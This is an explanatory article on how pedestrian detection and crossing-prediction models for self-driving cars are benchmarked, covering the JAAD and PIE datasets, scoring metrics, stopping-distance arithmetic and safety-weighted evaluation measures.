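# Testing vision systems that detect pedestrians and their actions before they are deployed in cars

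## What the vision system has to do and how it is scored

Pedestrian detection and pedestrian-action detection are two jobs of the camera systems in cars that drive or brake themselves. Detection means finding each person in a camera image and drawing a rectangle, the bounding box, around them. Action detection means judging from video what a detected person is doing or is about to do, above all whether they are about to step into the road. Learned models do both jobs: engineers train them on large collections of labelled images and clips and do not write rules for what a person looks like. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, and more than half of the dead are vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists, according to World Health Organization figures that Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) cite in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*

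Before a system goes on the road, carmakers, regulators and researchers want to know how often it will miss someone and how severe the consequences will be. Their evidence includes scores on recorded video, track tests with dummies, and crash records of cars already in service. Much of the published work uses recorded video, and readers need to know how a car gets from camera images to braking to understand the scores.

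### From camera image to brake

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes an ordinary encounter in which a woman walks towards the kerb looking at her phone. She looks up and slows down because a car is still coming. The driver slows down too, and she speeds up and crosses.

Suppose that software drives that car. The camera delivers a stream of images, 30 a second in typical research footage. For each image, the detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software drops those that score below a chosen threshold. A tracker then links the boxes in successive images that probably belong to the same woman. The track gives her direction and speed across the image, and it can continue through an image or two in which the detector misses her. The action model takes roughly the last half-second of the track, often together with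 her posture, the picture around her and the speed of the ego vehicle (the car that carries the camera), and outputs a score for how likely she is to cross. A planner uses that score and her estimated distance to pick a path and a speed, and a controller operates the brakes. Many cars also have radar or laser sensors, but the order of the steps stays much the same.

Errors early in this chain affect the later stages. *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* describes a small working system from 2022 with one camera, a distance estimate and a brake controller. The car stopped reliably when the team gave the controller a clean, artificial signal for a pedestrian at a set distance. The team then tested the distance estimates with the car parked and a person standing 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres away. The estimates were noisy at every distance and worse farther out, and the noise caused problems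 in the braking tests.

### Finding, recognising and predicting

Detection locates a person. Recognising what that person is doing now is a separate task, which includes telling whether they are walking or standing and whether they are looking at the car. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) uses labels of this kind, and *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) treats walking or standing as a separate problem. The frames the model receives already show the action, so a human checker can confirm the answer by looking at them.

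In crossing prediction, a model must predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross after the last frame it sees. Most later work follows the form of the task that Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos set out in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*. The model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, and must output yes or no. The last of these frames falls one to two seconds before the event, and this gap is called the time to event. The event is the moment the person starts to cross or, if they never cross, the last frame in which they are visible. The gap leaves some time for an emergency manoeuvre, and the three researchers considered longer forecasts impractical in city traffic. Several earlier teams had also tested their models on frames from after the crossing had begun, which is much easier because the model only has to recognise that the person is crossing.

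Pedestrians can want to cross without doing so. For the data set *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues showed raters 1,842 short clips and collected 15 answers per clip on whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, on a five-step scale from a definite yes to a definite no. By these ratings, 512 people wanted to cross and did so in front of the car, 898 wanted to and did not, and 430 did not want to. Nearly two thirds of those who wanted to cross therefore did not do so in front of the car, and a system that braked for all of them would often brake for people who stayed out of its path. The raters rarely made the more dangerous mistake, as only two people crossed after being judged not to want to. The raters had trouble with people distracted by a phone at the kerb and with bus stops close to a crossing.

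Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" are about equally common in the literature, although nearly all papers are about predicting actions. They also separate the action from the risk, because a pedestrian can cross well clear of the car's path.

Whether a pedestrian who wants to cross does so depends partly on the car. The woman with the phone crossed because the driver slowed down. If he had kept his speed, she might have waited and crossed behind the car, and the label would have been "not crossing", because the labels count only crossings in front of the ego vehicle. A recorded clip contains only one driver's behaviour, and nobody can rerun it with the driver behaving differently.

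### JAAD and PIE

In 2024, Rasouli and Kotseruba named JAAD and PIE as the most used data sets for this work, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) still relies on them. Researchers at York University in Toronto built both data sets.

JAAD consists of 346 clips, each five to fifteen seconds long, cut from about 240 hours of driving in Canada, Ukraine, Germany and the United States. Most come from Kremenchuk, Ukraine, and most show daytime streets, with some snow, rain and low sun and only a few night scenes. The standard benchmark uses 323 of the clips, leaving out those with low resolution, bad weather or darkness. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page lists 2,786 pedestrians, all with bounding boxes and a tag for occlusion, meaning that something hides part or all of the person.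 Only the 686 who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention also have behaviour labels, which record frame by frame whether they walk, stand, look at the traffic or cross. Of these, 495 cross and 191 do not. Further labels record age, gender, clothing, group size, weather, traffic lights and crosswalks. The labels describe the car's own motion only in words such as "moving slow" or "speed up".

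JAAD also labels intention, but poorly. The annotators gave every bystander "no intention" and everyone else "intention to cross", with no check against human judgement. Rasouli and Kotseruba declined to use the labels for that reason.

PIE has over six hours of continuous footage from downtown Toronto, filmed in daytime in sunny or overcast weather. Its 1,842 pedestrians stay in view for 401 frames on average, or about 13 seconds, against about 4 seconds in JAAD. Each has boxes, behaviour labels and an average human rating of their wish to cross. Occlusion is marked "partial" when something hides between 25 and 75 per cent of the person, and "full" above that. Unlike JAAD, PIE includes measured data on the car. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page lists speed, heading and GPS position for the footage. PIE is therefore better for studying how a pedestrian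 and a moving car affect each other, though only in one city and in good weather.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Take an invented test in which a model judges 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 cross.

| | Person crossed | Person did not cross |
|---|---|---|
| Model output "will cross" | 80 | 60 |
| Model output "will not cross" | 20 | 840 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 80 plus 840 out of 1,000, or 92 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 140, or 57 per cent. Recall is the share of real crossings that the model catches, here 80 of 100, and the other 20 per cent is the miss rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm for everybody.

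The 92 per cent is only two percentage points higher than the score of a program that always answered "will not cross". That program would reach 90 per cent on this test and miss all 100 people who stepped out.

All four figures also depend on the threshold chosen, which is the score above which the model's output counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more crossings and usually raises more false alarms. AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a random person who crossed has a higher score than a random person who did not. If three people who crossed have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two who did not have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. However, a car has to run at one threshold,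 and a good AUC does not guarantee that any single threshold is good enough. It also does not guarantee calibration, which would mean that people with a score of 0.8 cross 80 per cent of the time.

Scoring detection also requires a rule for when a detector's box matches the labelled box, because the two rarely line up exactly. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. They share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. This counts as a match under the common threshold of 0.5. If the detector's box sits 20 pixels to the right, the figure drops to 0.33, and the result counts as both a missed person and a false alarm.

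The scoring program usually processes the boxes from most to least confident and matches each labelled person only once, so a second box on the same person also counts as a false alarm. Testers report precision and recall, or the miss rate at a fixed number of false alarms per image. They don't report accuracy because it depends on the number of correct rejections, which has no useful value when an image contains countless places without a person. A matched box can still be a poor basis for braking. A box that cuts off the bottom fifth of a person has an overlap of 0.8 and passes easily, but software that estimates distance from where the feet meet the road would place that person too far away.

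### Why a second matters

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes act and a the braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 7 metres before it starts to slow and another 14 while braking, about 21 in all. At 27 km/h (7.5 m/s) the total is about 8 metres. Speed enters the braking term squared, so roughly halving the speed cuts that part to less than a third.

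If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car at 27 km/h stops well short of them. The car at 50 km/h is 8 metres from the person when its brakes take hold, and it hits them at about 32 km/h. If a correct prediction had started the same braking one second earlier, the car would have been 14 metres farther back and stopped about 8 metres short of the person.

These figures are favourable. *VLM-VPI* (2026) puts 0.7 g, almost the same deceleration, near the limit on a good dry road. For wet roads, *Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p protocol* (2016) assumes 4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 50 km/h to 31 metres. The half-second is also optimistic. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments for Automated Vehicle* (2023) allows up to 0.4 seconds to classify and track a newly detected person, but one second before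 the car responds. With that delay and the paper's braking value of 6.5 m/s², the car needs 29 metres to stop.

An early warning does not always require an emergency stop, because slowing down early shortens the stopping distance. But each of the 60 false alarms in the table would slow the car unnecessarily, and hard braking is risky for the traffic behind.

### From a score to an approval

A benchmark score is an average over the scenes its makers happened to record. The people who approve a car need to know whether the system's remaining failures are rare enough and mild enough in its operational design domain, the engineering standards' term for the stated roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is approved to operate. PIE was recorded on dry daytime streets in one city centre, so a PIE score gives hardly any support to an approval for rainy nights.

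It is hard to tell from recall how often a system will fail on the road. Recall is the share of recorded cases that the system detects, while the approver needs the number of failures per hour or per kilometre, which also depends on how many people the car meets. Failures also cluster. If a detector missed a person in one frame out of ten and each miss were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be one in ten billion. The real chance is higher because whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is usually still there in the next. The severity of a failure depends on the speeds the approval covers. In the example of the two cars 15 metres from the pedestrian, the same late detection is harmless at 27 km/h and may kill at 50 km/h.

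On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and keep monitoring the cars after deployment. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date, while WAM expected the rules to apply about a month after adoption. Manufacturers commonly present this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Benchmark scores are only one part of a safety case.

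## What a benchmark accuracy figure contains

Papers on crossing prediction usually report one accuracy figure per data set, such as 89 per cent on JAAD. The figure depends on which pedestrians are in the test, how many of them cross, and how long before the event the prediction is made. Changing any of these can affect the figure more than using a better model does.

### The protocol of 2021

Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos published their benchmark in 2021 because earlier results were hard to compare. They listed 14 models from 2017 to 2020 that used JAAD or PIE. One took a single frame as input, and another took ten seconds of video. Five predicted only one frame ahead, while others predicted up to three seconds ahead. Six were tested on frames from the whole time a pedestrian was in view, including when the person was already crossing.

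Frames of people already crossing inflate a model's accuracy score. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of frames that show someone already crossing and 65 per cent of frames from before the first step. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the published accuracy is 80 per cent. But to be useful in a car, the prediction has to come before the first step, when the model is right only 65 per cent of the time.

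The benchmark closed this gap, because its 16 frames always end one to two seconds before the event. It also specified which pedestrians are in the test set. The JAAD test set has 117 clips with 1,023 pedestrians, 276 of whom have behaviour labels. The PIE test set is one of that dataset's six recording sets and has 719 pedestrians.

The benchmark's 16-frame windows overlap, so each person contributes several. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) followed the protocol and got 4,770 training windows from PIE's 880 training pedestrians, or between five and six each on average. Windows of the same person show the same clothes, street and gait, so they add little independent evidence. The 276 people with behaviour labels therefore make a small test. If a model is right for 74 per cent of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. New models often beat the previous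 best by one to three points, which is less than that margin.

### What a model scores by always giving the same answer

*Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) reports that 490 of the 2,580 people in the full JAAD set cross. A program that always answered "not crossing" would be right for the other 2,090, or 81 per cent. In the behavioural subset, which contains only the people with behaviour labels, 402 of 648 cross. Always answering "crossing" there would give a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77.

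These shares are for the whole data sets, and a model's score comes from the test split alone. The share of crossing cases in a test can be worked out from a model's published accuracy A, precision P and recall R:

share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

Dividing a model's error rate by its number of errors per crossing case, counting both misses and false alarms, gives the share of crossing cases in the test set. One of the 2021 models had an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.84 on full JAAD. Its error rate was therefore 0.16, and it made 0.876 errors per crossing case (0.16 misses and 0.716 false alarms), so crossings made up about 18 per cent of the test cases. Other models in the benchmark give similar values for full JAAD, and about 62 per cent for the behavioural subset. Both shares are close to those in the whole sets. A model that always answered "not crossing"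 would be right in about 82 per cent of the full JAAD test cases.

Kotseruba and colleagues also built their own model, PCPA, which combines the image around the pedestrian with the person's position and posture and, on PIE, the car's speed. The table compares PCPA with giving the same answer every time, using each answer's share of the whole dataset.

| Test set | What gives the answer | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
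|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full JAAD | Always "not crossing" | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full JAAD | PCPA | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Behavioural subset | Always "crossing" | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Behavioural subset | PCPA | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

On the full JAAD dataset, PCPA's accuracy of 85 per cent is only three or four percentage points higher than that of a program that always gives the same answer without looking at any images. Its AUC of 0.86 is better evidence that the model learned something. On the behavioural subset, PCPA had lower accuracy and F1 than the constant answer, and its AUC was no better than guessing.

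A model can be useful even if it is less accurate than always predicting the more common class. Kotseruba and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training so that the models would catch more of its cases, at the risk of more errors on the common class. This weighting cannot explain an AUC of 0.50, because AUC does not depend on how common each class is.

*Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) lists baselines that always give the same answer beside its results. On the PIE dataset's labels for whether someone wants to cross, always answering "yes" had an accuracy of 82 per cent and an F1 of 0.90, compared with 79 per cent and 0.87 for the model published with PIE. The paper's full model also had an accuracy of 82 per cent, but its AUC was 0.83, against 0.73 for the PIE model. An accuracy of 82 per cent could therefore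 come from a program that ignores the video or from a model that distinguishes fairly well between people who want to cross and people who don't.

### How easy cases raise the average

PCPA's accuracy was 27 points higher on full JAAD than on the behavioural subset. The full set adds about 1,900 people, almost none of whom cross. Most of them are far from the road and walk alongside the traffic, which makes them easy to tell from someone about to step into the road.

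A calculation with invented rates shows how this affects the average. Of the 1,023 pedestrians in the full test, 276 have behaviour labels and 747 do not. A model that is correct for 60 per cent of the 276 and 95 per cent of the 747 has an accuracy of 85.6 per cent. A second model that is correct for 50 per cent of the 276 and 99 per cent of the 747 has an accuracy of 85.8 per cent. The second model scores higher on the benchmark even though it is correct less often for the pedestrians with behaviour labels, who are the ones who matter to the driver.

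Kotseruba and colleagues found something similar in their real results. They checked which cases three models, one using a single frame and two using video, all got right or all got wrong. When the models were trained and tested on the full set instead of the behavioural subset, the share of crossing cases that all three missed rose from 3 to 10 per cent, and the share that all three got right fell from 69 to 40 per cent. For people who did not cross, the share that all three got right rose from 1 to 70 per cent.

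Average accuracy still rose, from 61 to 79 per cent for one video model and from 62 to 84 per cent for the other. Their F1 scores fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and from 0.75 to 0.63 respectively, partly because crossing had become the rarer class. Kotseruba and colleagues concluded that most of the accuracy gain came from people on the pavement, at the expense of performance on people close to the road.

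Accuracy also depends on a person's size in the image. On PIE, some models were almost always right about people more than 500 pixels tall. These people are close to the camera, and the car is typically stationary or moving very slowly. Accuracy dropped markedly for people less than 80 pixels tall, who are usually farther away. A moving car has to judge people at that distance to brake gently.

The researchers could not find out what makes a case hard, so it is difficult to predict from the benchmark where a model will fail on the road. The cases that all, some or none of the three models got right hardly differed in time to event, box size, distance from the kerb or whether the person looked at the traffic. They also hardly differed in occlusion, although very few of the windows were heavily occluded. The cases that all three models missed often had low contrast, and some were crowded.

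### Time to event and single frames

Predictions get harder the earlier the model has to make them. On PIE, the accuracy of all three models fell gradually, by up to 20 per cent, as the time to event grew from one second to two. On the behavioural subset of JAAD, the decline was smaller and less regular, perhaps because the car moves more slowly there and people look larger. On the full JAAD dataset, accuracy did not decline, because people far from the road are easy to classify at any time.

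The published score averages over the whole range from one to two seconds, so on PIE it overstates how reliable a two-second warning is.

Always answering "not crossing" would give an accuracy of 82 per cent on full JAAD. A model that saw only the last frame also scored 82 per cent, higher than 10 of the 13 other model variants, which used several frames. Three of the recurrent models, which process the frames in order, had accuracies of 79 or 80 per cent but a higher AUC than the single-frame model (0.79 against 0.75), so by that measure they were better at telling pedestrians who would cross from those who would not.

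On PIE, the single-frame model reached 71 per cent, slightly below the 72 per cent achieved by always giving the same answer. The recurrent models reached 81 to 83 per cent, except ConvLSTM, which uses only images and scored below 60. Kotseruba and colleagues thought the results might differ between the data sets because of how people were chosen. JAAD's behavioural data concentrate on people who clearly intend to cross, while PIE includes many who stand or walk near the road for other reasons. A good JAAD score is therefore weak evidence that a model can use movement.

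### The 2024 proposal

Three years later, Rasouli and Kotseruba proposed a different way of scoring. They tested four models, including PCPA, on three separate tasks. In intention estimation, the model predicts whether the person wants to cross, with the answers "no", "unsure" and "yes" taken from PIE's human ratings. In action prediction, it predicts whether the person will cross in front of the car, now one to three seconds ahead. In event risk assessment, it predicts how close to the centre of the image the person will be three seconds later. For this task, they divided the image into 12 vertical strips and grouped them into six risk classes, with the highest risk in the middle.

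They also extended the metrics in three ways. They added scores that correct for classes of unequal size to the usual ones. An example is balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on this measure.

The second change was to weight the cases. In action prediction, early answers count more. Before scaling, a prediction made t seconds ahead has the weight

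w = exp(−½ (d/0.3)²), with d = (3 − t)/3

The weight is 1 at three seconds, 0.54 at two and 0.08 at one, so a correct answer at three seconds counts about 12 times as much as a correct answer at one second. In risk assessment, people who end up near the centre of the image count more.

The third change was to score each pedestrian as a whole. The strict version counts a model as right about a pedestrian only if it answers correctly in every window. The milder version averages the model's confidence over the windows. Rasouli and Kotseruba also measured how much the confidence changed from one window to the next.

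The strict score made the largest difference in action prediction. PedFormer, the best model on PIE, had an accuracy of 89 per cent and an F1 of 0.79 over all windows, but 80 per cent and 0.65 when its predictions for a person had to be correct throughout. On JAAD its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.28. Its predictions often changed within two seconds, and a car that acted on them could brake, release the brakes and brake again.

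Weighting by time had little effect by comparison. PedFormer's accuracy on PIE went from 89 to 88 per cent and its precision from 0.85 to 0.81. These averages do not show the steep fall that the 2021 study found on PIE, though the windows and most of the models were different.

The intention results again need to be compared with a baseline. About 75 per cent of the PIE test windows show someone who wants to cross, so a model that always predicted this would be about 75 per cent accurate. The four models had accuracies between 70 and 76 per cent. Their best balanced accuracy was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for guessing among the three classes. The ranking also changed with the task. PedFormer, which relies mainly on movement, had the lowest accuracy for intention but was the best on PIE for action and risk.

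The system's accuracy for risk on PIE was 80 per cent, or 65 per cent when people near the centre of the image counted more. It was most accurate at the edges, where many people stay where they are.

Rasouli and Kotseruba also split the PIE action results by condition, using average precision, which is precision averaged over the thresholds. A random ranking scores roughly the share of cases in which the pedestrian crosses. PedFormer scored 0.93 for walking pedestrians and 0.82 for standing ones. It scored 0.95 when the car was stationary and 0.16 when the car was moving faster than 30 km/h.

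The fall in PedFormer's score at higher speeds partly reflects a fall in the share of crossing cases, from 79 per cent of windows when the car was stationary to about 4 per cent above 30 km/h. Given these shares, PedFormer did much better than guessing in both conditions. But with a score of 0.16 above 30 km/h, most of its alarms there would be false at most thresholds.

In 792 of the 1,255 crossing windows in the PIE test, the car was already standing still, so these windows account for nearly two thirds of the recall figure. Only 25 windows come from a car travelling above 30 km/h, the speeds at which a missed pedestrian is most likely to die. Since each person who crosses supplies about six windows, those 25 may show only a handful of people.

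### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models clearly improve on PCPA. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion*, a July 2026 paper, introduced a model called ADAPT. Each cell gives accuracy, AUC and F1, in that order.

| Model | PIE | Full JAAD | Behavioural subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA (2021) | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.71 |
| TrajFusionNet (2025) | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.82 |
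| ADAPT (2026) | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.83 |

TrajFusionNet predicts the position of the pedestrian's box and the car's speed over the next two seconds, then uses that forecast to decide whether the person will cross. ADAPT adds estimates of distance and a map of what each part of the image shows. Both beat the constant answer on all three test sets, but on full JAAD they miss about one crossing case in five (recall is 0.82 for TrajFusionNet and 0.78 for ADAPT).

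Neither paper reports its scores by subset, such as standing pedestrians, fast cars or two-second warnings. Landry and Akhloufi show three errors, which are too few to establish how common such errors are. In the first, the car has stopped at a zebra crossing to let others pass, and a person standing beside the crossing suddenly steps out. The model predicted "not crossing". In the second, the car is turning, which makes someone walking along the roadside seem to move across the image, and the model raised a false alarm. In the third, a person leaves a shop in poor light and walks straight into the road, and the model missed them.

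Small differences between recent scores also need care, because the reported figures for a single model can vary. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* gives ADAPT's AUC on the behavioural subset as 0.73, 0.70 and 0.72 in different places. It lists PCPA's accuracy on full JAAD as 77 per cent, while Landry and Akhloufi list 83 and the original PCPA paper 85. That eight-point range is larger than the six-point difference between the original PCPA result and ADAPT's.

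The same paper's PIE comparison includes two earlier models with lower accuracies than ADAPT but higher F1 scores (0.92 and 0.91, against 0.83). For these two models, the formula for the share of positive cases gives about 70 to 80 per cent, but only 28 per cent of PIE's pedestrians cross. The scores fit much better if "not crossing" was the positive class. With that scoring, a model that always answered "not crossing" would get an F1 of 0.84.

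Vision-language models, a newer approach, learn from images and text together. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an accuracy of 83 per cent, an F1 of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.86 for one of them, ClipCross, on the PSI 1.0 data set. The paper's own smaller model had an accuracy of 88 per cent, an F1 of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.94.

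That comparison is uneven because the smaller model uses prepared features instead of raw video. Some of these features come from descriptions written by people who watched the clips, and a car on the road would not have such descriptions. PSI's labels also record how people judged a pedestrian's intention, so scores on PSI cannot be compared with those on JAAD and PIE.

The model by Ashayer and colleagues scored lower on the larger and more varied PSI 2.0, with an F1 of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.79. Its precision and recall imply that the pedestrian crosses in about 60 per cent of the test cases, so always answering "crossing" would give an F1 of about 0.75. Ashayer and colleagues report results separately for people who cross and people who do not, but not by speed, light or time to event.

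### What the common protocol made possible

Benchmarks are useful because they allow these comparisons, most of which nobody could make before 2021. With a fixed test and public code, a team can run older models under the same conditions as its own. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) compared a new model with three earlier ones soon after the benchmark appeared, using the benchmark's software and data split.

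Shared tests can also show that a design choice matters less than its inventors thought. Kotseruba and colleagues found that several ways of combining the inputs in recurrent models gave almost the same accuracy on PIE. The protocol also shows real progress. On the behavioural subset, which leaves out the easy pedestrians, AUC has risen from 0.50 for PCPA, which is no better than chance, to about 0.70 for ADAPT, which is still far from reliable.

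These benefits depend on teams keeping to the protocol, and some do not. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses windows of nine frames and its own division of JAAD into 70 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. Because the windows overlap, a division that separates windows of the same person can result in a model being tested on nearly the same images it was trained on. This would inflate its score, and the accuracy figure would not show that it had happened.

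## Scores that weight errors by their danger

Two detectors can have the same recall and differ greatly in safety. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with ten pedestrians in view, and each detector finds nine of them. One detector misses a person on the far pavement, 35 metres ahead and 12 metres to the side. The other misses a person standing in the car's lane, 20 metres ahead. Recall is 90 per cent for both, but only the miss in the lane is likely to end in a collision.

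Several research groups have therefore proposed scores that weight a dangerous miss more heavily than a harmless one. They disagree about what makes a miss dangerous, and the definition used can change which detector scores best.

### Weights from distance, course and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1. They first subtract the car's velocity from the object's, which makes it possible to treat the car as standing still. They then extend the object's course in a straight line and work out three quantities: its distance from the car now, the closest distance at which it will pass, and the time until it gets there. Each quantity x has its own weight

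κ = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)

where Z is a limit chosen by the tester, beyond which the weight is zero. The three weights combine into one:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_course)(1 − κ_time)

Safety-weighted recall is then

R = Σκ′(found) / [Σκ(found) + Σκ(missed)]

Here κ comes from the labelled positions and speeds, κ′ comes from the detector's own estimates, and R cannot exceed 1.

One setting in the paper uses limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds. With these limits, if the person in the lane stands one metre off the car's centre line, their three weights are 0.36, 0.96 and 0, which combine to 0.97. The person on the far pavement is beyond all three limits, so their weight is 0. If the other eight pedestrians' weights add up to 2 and the detectors estimate all positions correctly, the detector that missed the person on the pavement has a safety-weighted recall of 100 per cent, and the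 one that missed the person in the lane has 2/2.97, or 67 per cent.

The paper also uses limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. These give a missed pedestrian a weight of 1.00 in the lane and 0.93 on the far pavement, so the two misses count almost equally. Those limits may suit cars, which travel far in eight seconds, but they hardly separate pedestrians by danger.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors with 1,500 combinations of limits, using nuScenes, a data set of 1,000 short driving scenes. They counted only cars, so the results do not cover pedestrians. They also weighted precision, so that a false alarm close to the car lowered the score more, and combined precision and recall into a weighted average precision. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 1,425 of the 1,500 combinations when a detection had to lie within four metres of the true position, and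 in 567 when it had to lie within half a metre. The gaps between the best detectors were small. With a one-metre limit, the detector with the highest ordinary score led the runner-up by 0.837 to 0.835, but trailed it by 0.877 to 0.881 in one weighted version.

The formula has two weaknesses for pedestrians. Because κ′ is in the numerator, a detector scores higher if it places detected people closer to the car than they really are, which can offset a missed person. The formula also weights people as if they will keep their present speed and direction, so someone walking along the kerb can have a low weight until they turn into the road.

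### Impact speed and the type of road user

These weights do not depend on what the car would hit or how hard. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), by Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, includes both factors in a measure they first published in 2020.

For detection, the calculation starts from

S = ½ [1 − (misses + false alarms)/(real objects) + average overlap of matched boxes]

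with a stricter standard for boxes close to the car. The program then predicts everyone's position over the time the car needs to brake to a standstill, plus 10 per cent. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes closer than a minimum safe distance, which Volk and colleagues take from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules. For each critical miss, the program estimates the impact speed and checks whether the road user has a crumple zone. The result is a factor of 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury, or 0 for a probable death. The worst factor in the frame multiplies the score.

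The paper scores a detector on a street scene from KITTI, an older driving data set. The detector found five of the scene's nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision is 5/5, or 100 per cent, and its recall is 5/9, or 56 per cent. Two of the four missed objects were safety-critical, including a cyclist on a collision course. The cyclist would probably die at the assumed speed, so the factor and the safety score are both 0.

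If the five boxes overlapped the labelled ones by 80 per cent on average, and ignoring the stricter standard for near boxes, the score before the factor would be ½ (1 − 4/9 + 0.8), or 0.68, which counts as "very good" on the paper's scale. If the detector had found the two critical objects and missed two harmless ones instead, recall would still be 56 per cent and this score would still be 0.68. The danger is partly artificial because the researchers raised the speeds in the recording until a collision would occur.

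On a larger set of KITTI recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, had a safety score of 0.79 despite a recall of 14 per cent. Volk and colleagues explain that the scene had only two objects and that the one missed most often was too far away to matter. But the published formula gives a score of at most 0.57 at that recall, so the calculation probably includes a step missing from the description.

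### Objects and lanes in one score

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) scores object detection and lane detection together, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. For example, if the car misjudges its lane and steers towards the pavement, a pedestrian it failed to detect there is now in its path.

Each object has a criticality C and a severity I, both between 0 and 1, and its weight is C × I. For vehicles, C depends mainly on the time to collision. It is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and close to 0 at four. For a pedestrian, C is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they would walk in four seconds, usually five or six metres. The circle allows for sudden changes of direction, but its radius is zero for someone standing still at the kerb.

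Severity for pedestrians comes from a statistical model of real accidents. With impact speed V in km/h and age A in years, the probability of death is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A

This gives 5 per cent for a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h and 29 per cent for an 80-year-old. A similar formula gives the probability of serious injury, and the higher of the two resulting bands sets I. The conversion is lenient at low speeds. For a 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h, the model gives a 34 per cent probability of serious injury, but the measure treats any probability below 50 per cent as no harm or minor damage to the bodywork.

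In the object score, the worst miss counts 16 times and the next worst four times:

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The w are the weights of missed objects, with zero for those found, and the c are the criticalities. A lane score reflects how far ahead the system sees the lane, how far sideways it misplaces it, and whether the error leads into oncoming traffic. The two scores combine as

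S = 1 − {[(1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵]/2}^(1/5)

The fifth power keeps the result close to the worse score. With 0.2 for objects and a perfect 1.0 for lanes, S is 0.30, while the simple average would be 0.60. A final step lowers the score if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane and raises it slightly if good lane detection keeps the car away from the object.

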